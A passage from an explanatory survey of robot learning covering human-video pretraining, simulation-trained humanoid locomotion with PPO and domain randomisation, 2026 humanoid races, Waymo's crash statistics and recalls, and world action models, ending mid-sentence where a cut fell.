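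For skilled hands, the best-known scaling experiment is NVIDIA's *EgoScale*. The researchers trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of first-person video with estimated hand movements, over 20 times more than earlier projects had used. Prediction error on held-back human data followed a log-linear law:

L(H) = a − b × log H

where H is the number of hours and a and b are constants. Every doubling lowers the error by the same amount, so going from 20,000 to 40,000 hours would help as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The law has to break down eventually, because the error can't fall below zero. Within the range tested, lower error went along with better performance on real robots. After the human video, the model trained on a small amount of matched human and robot data, and average success was 54% higher than without the pretraining.

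Physical Intelligence found that human video can be of little use to a model that hasn't already learned from many kinds of robot data. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes tests in which part of the task appeared only in the human videos. For example, the robot data showed how to put eggs into cartons, while the videos showed how to sort eggs by colour into cartons. The researchers fine-tuned a model on both, and it began to learn from the videos as they increased the diversity of the robot data used in pretraining.

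Helix 2.5's pretraining included no robot data, which seems to contradict this, but the two experiments used human video differently. Physical Intelligence wanted the model to learn a new rule for a task from human video during fine-tuning, which only works if the model can already relate human hands to robot grippers. Figure first trained its model on a far larger collection of human video, then taught it every chore explicitly during fine-tuning. Figure's humanoid is also closer to a human in shape than a pair of arms with grippers, which may make the videos easier to use.

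### The people behind Index

Figure calls its collection of human behaviour Index, after the app people use to record it. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company first tried to buy data, but suppliers couldn't deliver enough variety or quality. It then ran its own app without publicity for four months. By the official launch in August 2026, people in 108 countries had downloaded the app 264,000 times and uploaded over 16 million videos, and Figure had paid them $15 million, a little under a dollar per video.

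Contributors film themselves cooking, cleaning and doing laundry, or working in restaurants, factories and offices. Every 1,000 hours of video covers 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. That is a new place about every nine hours, which is a good rate given the evidence that variety helps more than repetition. Before training, automatic filters remove poor videos, and analysts check samples from individual users for attempts to cheat the filters. Software then discards near-duplicates, balances the mix of tasks and adds written descriptions.

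By September, over 90,000 people were contributing each week. At 35 minutes of recordings per second, that averages about four hours per person per week, so for many of them this is a small part-time job. The recordings are used to teach robots to do the work being filmed. Figure openly tells customers in the announcement that people come to help clean their homes today, and that "eventually, a robot will do everything for you". A cleaner who records for Index is paid for the videos, while Figure can keep using them to train robots that compete with cleaners. Whether that is fair depends partly on how much contributors earn per hour, which the total paid out does not show.

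Privacy is difficult to protect because videos often include people other than the one who agreed to film. A video from a kitchen can show children or letters on a table, and one from a café can show customers. Figure also lets people book a contributor who brings a camera into their home or business while doing chores. Figure does not list blurring faces and documents among its processing steps, though it may happen elsewhere. When Figure presented an earlier Helix model, New Atlas worried that a server would hold a detailed walk-through of every customer's house. With Index, such footage can reach a server before anyone in the home has bought a robot.

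### Can video teach touch?

Rodney Brooks's doubts about humanoid dexterity apply to Index, because companies that train robots on video are not collecting touch data. Video can show where the fingers go but not how hard they press, so more hours of it would not provide the missing data.

Figure's engineering choices support part of the argument. In its earlier work on sorting parcels, the company fed force measurements into the policy to provide what *Scaling Helix* calls "a basic sense of touch". *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later model that takes input from fingertip touch sensors and cameras in the palms. According to Fox, the fingertips of Figure 03 can detect the weight of three grams, which is about a hundredth of the 3 newtons each finger of a simple gripper might need to hold an empty cup. But ordinary video can't teach a policy how to use these readings, so it has to learn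 that from robot data or practice.

The main evidence against Brooks is how much pretraining on human video raised success on chores that involve contact. EgoScale provides similar evidence from more delicate work with robotic fingers. So video is clearly useful for learning to handle objects, even without touch data. Tests with towels, toys and pillows are weaker evidence against Brooks's stronger claim, that this approach won't produce human-like dexterity, because these objects survive a grip that is too firm, and a pillow only has to end up in the top third of the bed.

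Fragile objects would be a better test. After Zhao asked why an earlier Figure demonstration used only plastic tableware, Adcock posted a video of the robot handling glass, but one video can't show how often the robot succeeds. Physical Intelligence's robot handled eggs, but it learned to place them from robot recordings and learned only how to sort them from human videos. A clearer experiment would compare policies with the same video pretraining, trained with and without fingertip readings, on a task such as lifting cups with hidden amounts of water. If the policies without touch did equally well even with paper cups, Brooks's objection would be much weaker.

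## Humanoids that learn to walk and run in simulation

A humanoid tidying a room has to stay upright as it bends for a toy or leans over a bed. Developers can train this skill almost entirely in simulation. A physics simulator computes how the robot's body moves under gravity, the torque of its motors and contact with the ground. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot can practise at once, and falls don't damage any hardware.

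Legs have advanced faster than hands mainly because walking is easier to learn in simulation. A walking robot touches little besides the ground, so the simulator only has to model the robot's body and the floor roughly right, and one goal (move as asked without falling) covers most of the training. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for about 1,000 simulated robots, using over 2 trillion simulated time steps. At 50 steps a second, that is more than 1,200 years of experience, which 160 graphics cards produced in about five days.

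### The balance layer of Helix 02

Helix 02, which Figure introduced in early 2026, controls a humanoid with three neural networks. The slowest, System 2, interprets the scene and the instruction. System 1 uses the cameras and touch sensors to set target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

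System 0 has 10 million parameters, about 500 times fewer than π0.7. It has to be small because it must finish running within a millisecond. It receives the state of the joints and the motion of the body, but no camera images. According to Figure, it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. Older humanoids often had separate controllers for walking and reaching, so they had to stop and steady themselves before picking anything up.

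Figure trained System 0 on over 1,000 hours of human motion, in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. The company has not published its reward or its update rule, but other teams have published theirs. The usual method goes like this:

1. Software converts recorded human movements into joint angles for the robot.
2. The simulator places a copy of the robot in the starting pose of a clip, and randomly sets the friction, mass and other physical properties.
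3. The policy tries to follow the clip and receives a reward at every step for how closely it matches.
4. An algorithm makes the movements that worked better than expected more likely.
5. After many rounds, engineers copy the finished network to the physical robot.

### A reward for moving like a person

*Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Stochastic Motion Tokenization* (2026) gives a typical reward for the third step:

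r = Σ_d w_d · exp(−σ_d · e_d²)

Here e_d is the difference between the robot and the human reference in one group of measurements, such as joint angles. The weight w_d sets how much that group counts, and σ_d sets how quickly the reward falls as the difference grows. The table applies the formula to a robot copying a person's walk. The settings are invented, with a weight of 0.6 and a σ of 10 for the knee angle, and a weight of 0.4 and a σ of 4 for the speed.

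| Situation | Knee error (radians) | Speed error (m/s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good copy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.54 + 0.34 = 0.88 |
| Knee too straight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.24 + 0.34 = 0.58 |
| Robot on the floor | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 + 0.01 = 0.01 |

The robot receives a reward at every step, so if it falls two seconds into a ten-second clip, it loses nearly all the reward for the remaining eight seconds. It therefore learns to balance even though the reward formula has no term for balance.

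Without a human reference, designers have to describe good walking themselves. The reward that Ai, Dai and colleagues used has 18 terms. Two reward the robot for matching the requested speed and turning rate, and the other 16 penalize things like jerky movements, hard footfalls and collisions between its own limbs. The resulting gait can still look strange. The humanoid Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre race in August 2026 leaning forward with both hands near its face. Xinhua's *Tien Kung Omni wins 400m race with a viral "shy run"* (2026) explains that nobody programmed this style, which came from reinforcement learning in simulation.

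### PPO and what clipping prevents

The standard algorithm for the fourth step is PPO (proximal policy optimization). In each round, the simulated robots run the current policy with some random variation. The computer then estimates the advantage A of each action, as in Recap. It also tracks the ratio ρ between the action's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data:

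ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Training changes the policy to maximize the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Ai, Dai and colleagues set ε to 0.2.

Suppose a robot starts to trip and takes a long step, which the old policy chose with a probability of 10%. The step prevents a fall, and its advantage is +2. Raising the probability to 12% raises the objective from 2 to 2.4. Raising it to 30% would make ρA equal to 6, but the clipped term stays at 2.4 and the formula takes the smaller number. Going beyond 12% therefore doesn't raise the objective any further in this round. For an action with the same starting probability but an advantage of −2, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 8%. If the probability instead rises to 30%, the minimum is −6, so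 the full penalty remains and training can correct the mistake.

The limit matters because training uses each batch of data several times. In the study of 1,000 robots, the computer made 20 updates from each batch of 98,304 steps, or about half a second from each of 4,096 simulated copies. Without clipping, those updates could overreact to a few lucky steps and produce a policy very different from the one that collected the data. The estimated advantages would no longer apply, and the robots might keep falling over in the next round. Clipping makes such large changes less likely but can't rule them out, because the same network controls all actions and an update for one can change the probability of another. Each humanoid in the study trained for 42,500 rounds, which adds up to about 2.6 years of practice across its simulated copies.

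### Randomising the simulator

No simulator matches the real robot exactly. A policy that trains in a single simulated world can come to depend on its particular friction or motor strength, and then fall when it meets a real floor. Domain randomisation varies these properties during training. If ξ stands for one set of properties, the goal is the policy with the highest average return over all of them:

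maximize E_ξ [return of π in the world ξ]

These are some of the final ranges that Ai, Dai and colleagues used:

| Property | Range |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient (static) | 0.05 to 2.0 |
| Motor strength | 50% to 150% of normal |
| Added mass | −2 to +2 kg |
| Delay before an action | none, or 20 milliseconds in 5% of cases |
| Sudden push | up to 1 m/s in each direction |

For example, suppose a gait with long strides slips if the coefficient of friction is below 0.4, and one with short strides slips only below 0.2. Long strides give a return of 100 and short ones 95, but a robot that slips falls and gets a return of zero. In a simulator with friction fixed at 0.8, training would produce long strides. If friction instead varies evenly from 0.05 to 2.0 across simulations, long strides slip in 18% of them and average 82, while short strides slip in 8% and average 88. Training then produces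 short strides. The robot gives up some speed on good floors to stay upright on slippery ones, so making the ranges wider than necessary reduces performance.

An untrained policy would learn little if the simulation began with slippery floors, weak motors and constant shoves. The ranges for these conditions start near zero and widen by 1% each time a simulated robot finishes an episode without falling and stays close to the requested speed. The network that estimates the advantages can also use exact information from the simulator, such as which feet are touching the ground. The policy uses only measurements the real robot can make, so it can run on the hardware without changes.

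Larger datasets and networks help here too. *SONIC* (2025), from NVIDIA, trained a controller similar to System 0 on 700 hours of human motion. Its performance improved steadily as the researchers added more varied movements and scaled up the network and computing power, to 42 million parameters and 21,000 GPU-hours. Training may soon take much less computing power. *SuperMimic* (2026) first trains a model of the robot's dynamics on data from a simulator. The computer can then calculate how a change in movement would affect the reward, instead of finding out by trial and error. After three hours of training on one GPU, the controller earned more reward than an earlier one that had trained for seven days on 128 GPUs.

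A video from Figure shows Helix 02, which uses such a balance layer, unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The robot worked for four minutes and made 61 separate movements without help. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. The Decoder points out that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic.

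### Races in Beijing

The best public results for humanoid walking and running in 2026 come from two competitions in Beijing, a half-marathon in April and the World Humanoid Robot Games in August. The figures below come from the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026), Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026), and the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026).

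| Race | Winning robot, 2026 | Winning robot, 2025 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | – | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 88 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s | 6 min 34.40 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 2 h 40 min 42 s | about 57 min |

The half-marathon winner, built by the phone maker Honor, averaged about 25 kilometres an hour and navigated by itself. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person steered it remotely. The Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that the organisers multiplied the times of steered robots by 1.2, which made this robot's adjusted time almost 58 minutes. About 40% of the robots ran autonomously. According to China Daily (2026), these robots used their own sensors to work out where they were, plan a path and avoid obstacles.

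The course had more than ten types of terrain, including slopes, curves and narrow sections. Only 6 of 21 robots finished in 2025, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*. In 2026, one robot still fell at the start line and another bumped into a barrier. The rules also allowed battery swaps, so a robot that finished may not have run the whole distance on one charge.

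No one steered the robot sprinters at the August Games. The Beijing government (2026) had announced that only fully autonomous robots could enter the 100 metres. Its later guide, *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), extends the requirement to all other competitive events except "the 100m and 400m hurdle races", presumably the hurdles at both distances. At the first Games, in 2025, people controlled many of the robots.

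The robots had more trouble stopping than running. After the 100-metre final, the champion and several others crashed into a padded barrier, and sparks flew from some of them. Staff carried almost all the runners away on stretchers, according to the Associated Press report *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Training with random pushes teaches a robot to catch itself after a stumble, but it also needs to stop safely, get up after a fall and continue its work. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering, makes a similar point in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), though he calls the speed a significant milestone.

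Hardware also contributed a lot to the records. Honor's half-marathon robot had liquid cooling, and the company lengthened its sprinting robot's legs by 10 centimetres to 1.05 metres. Scott Walter, a robotics analyst, told Live Science that the winning sprinters were lighter because they had no hands and fewer joints in the arms, hips and ankles. Walter considers locomotion "mostly solved", but a robot without hands can't do chores such as emptying a dishwasher. A better test of progress towards useful robots would require a single machine to run, stop, climb stairs and then work with its hands.

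### One policy for many bodies

Most controllers work on only one model of robot. Ai, Dai and colleagues tested whether training a policy on more bodies lets it control one it was not trained on. They generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying the number of knees, the size of the limbs and the range of the joints. They trained a separate expert for each body with PPO. Then they trained one policy to imitate the experts, giving it a description of each body's joints along with the sensor readings.

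The researchers tested this policy on robot bodies they had left out of training. As they increased the number of training bodies from about 40 to 817, the average reward rose from 18 to nearly 30. Collecting more data from the smallest set of bodies soon stopped helping, which matches the finding from handheld grippers that variety matters more than repetition. For robots with four or six legs, the gains levelled off at around 100 bodies of the same type, but humanoids kept improving, probably because they are less stable.

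The policy then controlled two real robots from the Chinese company Unitree without further training. The four-legged Go2 walked on grass, cobblestones and gravel, and when the researchers restricted one of its knees, it walked with a stable limp. The H1 humanoid walked less well, and only on a flat laboratory floor. Neither robot was in the training set, but the researchers had partly modelled the simulated bodies on them. The most similar simulated humanoid differed from the H1 by about 10 centimetres in height. The experiment shows that the policy can adapt to bodies similar to those it trained on.

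Later work covers more real humanoids. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports that a single policy controlled seven of them after training on randomly varied bodies. Zhang, Gu and Zhang (2026) found in *X-WBC* that training one controller on several humanoids together improved how well it followed human movements. If training one controller for different bodies continues to work, a company could release a new robot without training its balance from scratch, and a damaged robot might be able to keep walking.

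### Why hands are harder to simulate

A small error in simulated contact matters much more for a finger than for a foot. Suppose that pressing two hard surfaces together by an extra tenth of a millimetre adds 10 newtons of force. When a 61-kilogram humanoid stands still, the ground pushes up with about 600 newtons, so the error is less than 2%. But for a gripper's finger holding an empty cup, 10 newtons is more than three times the force needed.

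Soft objects are also hard to simulate. A rigid cup has only six degrees of freedom, but a towel can bend anywhere, so the simulator has to track thousands of points on it and the contacts between its folds. Someone also has to build a simulated version of every object and write a reward for every task. A robot can practise walking almost anywhere with just a simulated floor and a speed command, but a robot that cleans kitchens would need simulated drawers, jars, sponges and food, along with rules for deciding when a pan is clean.

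Policies trained in simulation can do much worse on real robots. *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports that a policy trained with ordinary randomisation stacked objects in 88.5% of simulated trials but only 58.3% of real ones. When an AI model adjusted the randomisation during training, the success rates were 93.1% in simulation and 85.7% in reality. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five policies trained only on simulated data succeeded in 25% of trials on a real arm. It put a banana on a plate in 4 of 10 attempts and hung a mug on a rack in 1 of 10. These tasks were also difficult in simulation, so inaccurate physics explains only part of the failure.

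### FetchMan and other counterexamples

The strongest recent evidence that simulation can also teach humanoids to handle objects comes from *FetchMan* (2026), which trained a policy in more than 150,000 simulated scenes with no real-world data. The policy first learned to imitate simulated demonstrations. It then improved through reinforcement learning with a single reward for success, so the researchers did not have to write a reward for each part of the movement. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the policy walked to an object and grasped it 73.3% of the time in scenes new to it. Imitating simulated demonstrations alone produced worse performance than the full method.

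This is impressive because the robot had to see, walk and grasp in unfamiliar places, but the policy handled only one object in this test, and picking something up is much easier than using it. *SimToolReal* (2026) is better evidence of skill with the fingers. Its policy, also trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, used real tools from thin markers to heavy hammers. The researchers tested it in 120 trials covering 24 tasks, without training it on those particular tools or tasks. It matched policies specialised for individual tools and tasks.

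Robots trained in simulation can also compete with human operators. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a humanoid that opened various real doors up to 31.7% faster than people steering the same robot. In *VIRAL* (2025), a humanoid walked between tables, picking up and placing objects for up to 54 cycles in a row.

Building simulated objects may also become less of a bottleneck. *MolmoB0T* (2026) used automatically generated scenes to produce 1.7 million demonstrations, and policies trained on them worked on real robots handling unfamiliar objects. The researchers conclude that too little variety in simulated worlds limits progress more than any unavoidable difference between simulation and reality. In *SimScale* (2026), AI agents build the simulated objects, and the policies improved as the number of objects grew. But the MolmoB0T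 demonstrations don't include cloth. They involve rigid objects and objects with moving parts, such as hinges. Companies still train robots to fold towels using recordings of people and robots folding real ones.

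## Waymo's driverless cars and navigation in traffic

Driverless cars avoid the contact problem that makes robot hands hard to simulate, because they should touch only the road. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, are the most widely deployed robots that navigate with learned models. Waymo, the leading US operator, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020.

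By November 2026 Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Its service is available in 15 US metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, the cars completed about 357,000 rides a week in September, a figure calculated from the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Through June the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it was adding about 50 million a quarter. Waymo aims to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

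### From sensors to steering

A robotaxi has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A typical system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Software works out where the car is on a stored map.
2. Neural networks detect other vehicles, people and objects, and estimate their speeds.
3. Another network predicts several possible paths for each of them, with probabilities.
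4. A planner compares possible paths for the car and chooses one.
5. Controllers turn the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking.

The first step is mostly geometry. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres, which is more than the width of a lane, so the software also matches the lidar measurements to the map. (Drones can use a similar method when an enemy jams satellite signals.) It then combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the combined position is

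x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the wheel sensors put the car 20.0 metres from a stop line, with a typical error of 0.5 metres, and the lidar match puts it at 19.2 metres, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The combined estimate is 19.23 metres, because the lidar match counts 25 times as much.

Detection and prediction depend heavily on learning. Prediction is especially convenient to train because nobody has to label the examples. If a car records a cyclist approaching a parked van, the next few seconds of the recording show what the cyclist did, and that serves as the label.

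Planning usually combines learned models with rules that engineers write. One simple version chooses the path with the lowest expected cost:

cost(path) = Σₖ pₖ · c(path, k)

Here pₖ is the probability of future k, and c is the cost of taking the path if that future happens. For example, suppose there is a 2% chance that the cyclist will swing out around the van, and overtaking would then cause a collision. If a collision has a cost of 10,000 and each second of delay has a cost of 1, overtaking has an expected cost of 200, while waiting three seconds has a cost of 3. The car should wait unless the chance of a swerve is below 0.03%. A network that is slightly overconfident that cyclists won't swing out can therefore lead the planner to choose a dangerous path, even if the planner works perfectly.

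### Maps, remote helpers and unfamiliar rooms

The stored map contains lanes, kerbs, traffic lights and stop lines, so the car doesn't have to work out the layout of a junction while driving through it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider Waymo's safety data limited because its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Roadworks also make the maps out of date.

If the software can't interpret a scene, the car can request more information from a remote helper. The helper might explain that a lane is blocked, but the software keeps driving. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles and 73 an hour across the state. A modest team could handle that rate if the stops were spread evenly, but a power cut like San Francisco's in December 2025 darkens traffic lights across whole districts,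 so many cars can need help at once.

A robot entering an unfamiliar home has no stored map. It can build one while working out its own position, a common approach called simultaneous localisation and mapping. The robot measures the walls and furniture around it, moves, measures again, and finds the movement that best lines up the two sets of measurements. Small errors add up, so after a tour of the house the map may show the kitchen in two places. When the robot recognises a place it has already visited, the software can correct the map along the whole loop it has travelled. Figure's navigation model instead went straight from camera images to movement commands.

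Indoor robots have the advantage of moving slowly, and they can usually stop and look again. But homes have no lanes or rules about who goes first, and a robot may have to open a door before it can continue.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo compares its crash rate with the rate for human drivers in the same areas, which comes from police records. The table shows the results for the 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The expected counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are calculated with a standard method for rare events, on the assumption that the human rate is exact, which is reasonable because that rate is based on billions of miles.

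| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, those that injured cyclists by 86%, and those that injured motorcyclists by 82%. Among crashes between cars, the biggest drop was at intersections, with 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

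Earlier studies found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises a peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. A later peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

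Waymo raises the injury crash rate in its human benchmark because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo also weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the results don't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. They also don't show how safe the cars are on freeways, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

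Some of the benefit could come from newer vehicles or from empty ones. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no rider, so there was nobody in the car to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off fell just as much. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo addressed vehicle age in a study of insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that over the study's 25.3 million miles, bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving recent models.

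*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is the best independent check. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US car insurers fund. Researchers went through the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and bumps that a person wouldn't normally report. That left Waymo with 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Its crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

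The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, although the Austin sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but the gap between them shows how much the result for a single city depends on the method. IIHS also points out that other robotaxi companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

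### Why deaths take longer to assess

Waymo does not yet report deaths separately from serious injuries, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 2.7 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 7% chance of covering that distance without a death.

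A simple formula gives the distance needed. If human drivers have λ crashes per mile, a fleet that is equally dangerous will have about λM crashes in M miles, with a standard deviation of √(λM). A fleet that reduces the rate by a fraction r will typically fall outside the normal range of chance once rλM reaches 1.96√(λM), which means

M = (1.96/r)² / λ

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed if the fleet halves the rate | Miles needed if it cuts the rate by 80% |
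|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 10 million | 4 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 73 million | 29 million |
| Death | 0.01 | 1,500 million | 600 million |

Even over these distances, chance could hide the difference about half the time, so a careful study would need more miles. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would need about six more years to reach 1.5 billion miles. A fleet of 20,000 cars could cover the remaining distance in just over a year if each drove as much as today's cars do.

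Waymo's crash and mileage totals also combine many versions of its software, and a new version could be better or worse than the average of the old ones. Driving more miles can't solve this problem. Waymo therefore tests each version against acceptance criteria before release, then uses the crash data to check whether that process worked.

### One fault in every car

In 2025, people documented Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin with the buses' red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo's cars share their software, so any of them could repeat one car's mistake in the same situation. A human driver who did this might be fined, but other drivers wouldn't become more likely to do it.

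Because the cars share software, engineers can also correct them all at once. They can replay the recorded incident in simulation, vary the position of the bus and the timing of the stop arm, change the software, and check that the change doesn't cause new mistakes. Waymo said it had finished installing its correction on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December. A robotaxi recall can be a software update that doesn't require a trip to a garage.

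The problem continued after the update. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began examining the update in November 2026. Most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after Waymo finished installing it. An update can reach a fleet within days, but it may cover too few versions of the situation. With school buses, for example, whether a driver must stop depends on the lights, the stop arm and sometimes a barrier between the lanes.

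Something similar happened with freeway construction zones. Waymo stopped using freeways in the spring of 2026, and in June it recalled almost 4,000 cars. ABC13's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the software couldn't recognise some construction zones and ramp closures, and that NHTSA said every recalled car had the fault. Waymo returned to freeways at the end of July. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after three had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic.

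The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes the state calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the cars entered closed lanes 11 times. All 4,488 cars had to stay off freeways until Waymo finished a fix.

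Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed-lane fault, so neither shows up in its crash rates. A low crash rate is strong evidence about everyday situations but weaker evidence about a rare one that the whole fleet handles badly, especially if it suddenly becomes common.

### What carries over to robots with hands

Driving was easier to learn than housework partly because companies could collect data before the software was good enough to work alone. A trained person sat at the wheel and took over when necessary. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven this way. Driverless operation then added 271.3 million miles, which would take about 18 million hours, or roughly 2,000 years, at an assumed average of 15 miles an hour. That is 18 times as long as NVIDIA's full collection of human video. Even so, Google's project took 11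 years to produce a public driverless service.

A car is also simple to control. The planner mainly sets a steering angle and an acceleration, whereas a two-armed robot can need 14 numbers at every step. Waymo can use the same software on thousands of nearly identical cars. A new vehicle model still requires more testing, and in July 2026 Waymo was driving its Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars with a specialist on board.

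The greatest advantage driverless cars have had over robots that handle objects may be that they avoid contact. A car succeeds whether it passes a parked van with 60 or 70 centimetres to spare, while a gripper that is 10 centimetres off misses the cup. A simulator can also test the car's pass without calculating how the van would bend. A car can often stop when its software is uncertain, although stopping is dangerous on a freeway. A robot that stops halfway through pouring hot water may already have caused a spill.

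The navigation methods carry over well to robots that move through warehouses or hospitals without handling much. For robots with hands, Waymo is more useful as an example of how to run a fleet, with people on call, recordings of failures and updates for every machine. The AGIBOT robots that pooled their practice already work in a similar way. As with Waymo's cars, a fault in the shared software would affect the whole fleet, so a policy that squeezes one kind of cup too hard would do so in every home. Proving that such robots are safer than people would be harder than it is for cars, because nobody records how many accidents people cause per million hours of housework.

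## Amazon's FAR-1 and models that predict the next scene

A Waymo car predicts where a cyclist may go before it chooses its own path. A robot that handles objects would have to predict other things, such as how a towel will fall or how fast a glass will fill. Some developers now train one model to predict both the next few seconds of camera images and the movements that lead to them. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) named this kind of model a world action model and introduced DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter example from NVIDIA.

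DreamZero started as a video generator that had learned from web video how scenes change. The researchers then trained it on robot recordings to output movements as well. π0.7 does something similar when a separate model supplies its subgoal images. A plain world model predicts what will happen if the robot makes a given movement, but it can't control a robot until developers add something that chooses the movement (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026, *From World Models to World Action Models*).

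### Pouring a glass of water

Suppose a robot has to pour 200 millilitres of water into a glass, and 25 millilitres flow out while it tilts the jug back. It must start tilting the jug back when the glass holds 175 millilitres. The vision-language model inside a VLA learned mostly from still pictures and text, and a caption like "a woman pours water into a glass" doesn't describe how fast the water rises or when she stops. So the VLA has to learn the timing from robot demonstrations.

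In a video of someone pouring water from a jug, the stream lands in the glass and the water keeps rising for a moment after the jug starts to tilt back. A video generator has to learn this to predict the frames accurately, and it can do so without motor commands. In a world action model, the predicted water level can then affect when the arm tilts the jug back.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, exaggerates the difference between VLAs and models that predict the next scene when it says VLAs "react, but they don't imagine". A VLA that outputs movements for the next second has to anticipate to some extent, and with enough pouring demonstrations it could learn the same timing. The hope is that a model trained on video will need fewer demonstrations, though it still needs some to learn about weight and force.

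### One loss for images and movements

Let Z be the future frames, A the action chunk, o the observations so far and c the instruction. DreamZero learns the joint probability of frames and movements, which is the product of two factors:

p(Z, A | o, c) = p(Z | o, c) × p(A | o, Z)

A video generator already estimates the first factor. The second, called inverse dynamics, involves working out which movement leads from one scene to the next. If the jug is upright now and tilted by 10 degrees a moment later, few movements could have caused the change. Ordinary video can help a model learn the first factor, but learning the second requires recordings that include the robot's movements.

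The training uses flow matching, as in the π models, but applies it to a compressed version of the future frames as well as to the action chunk. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, give the simplest form of the loss. In the notation used for the π models, training minimizes the average of

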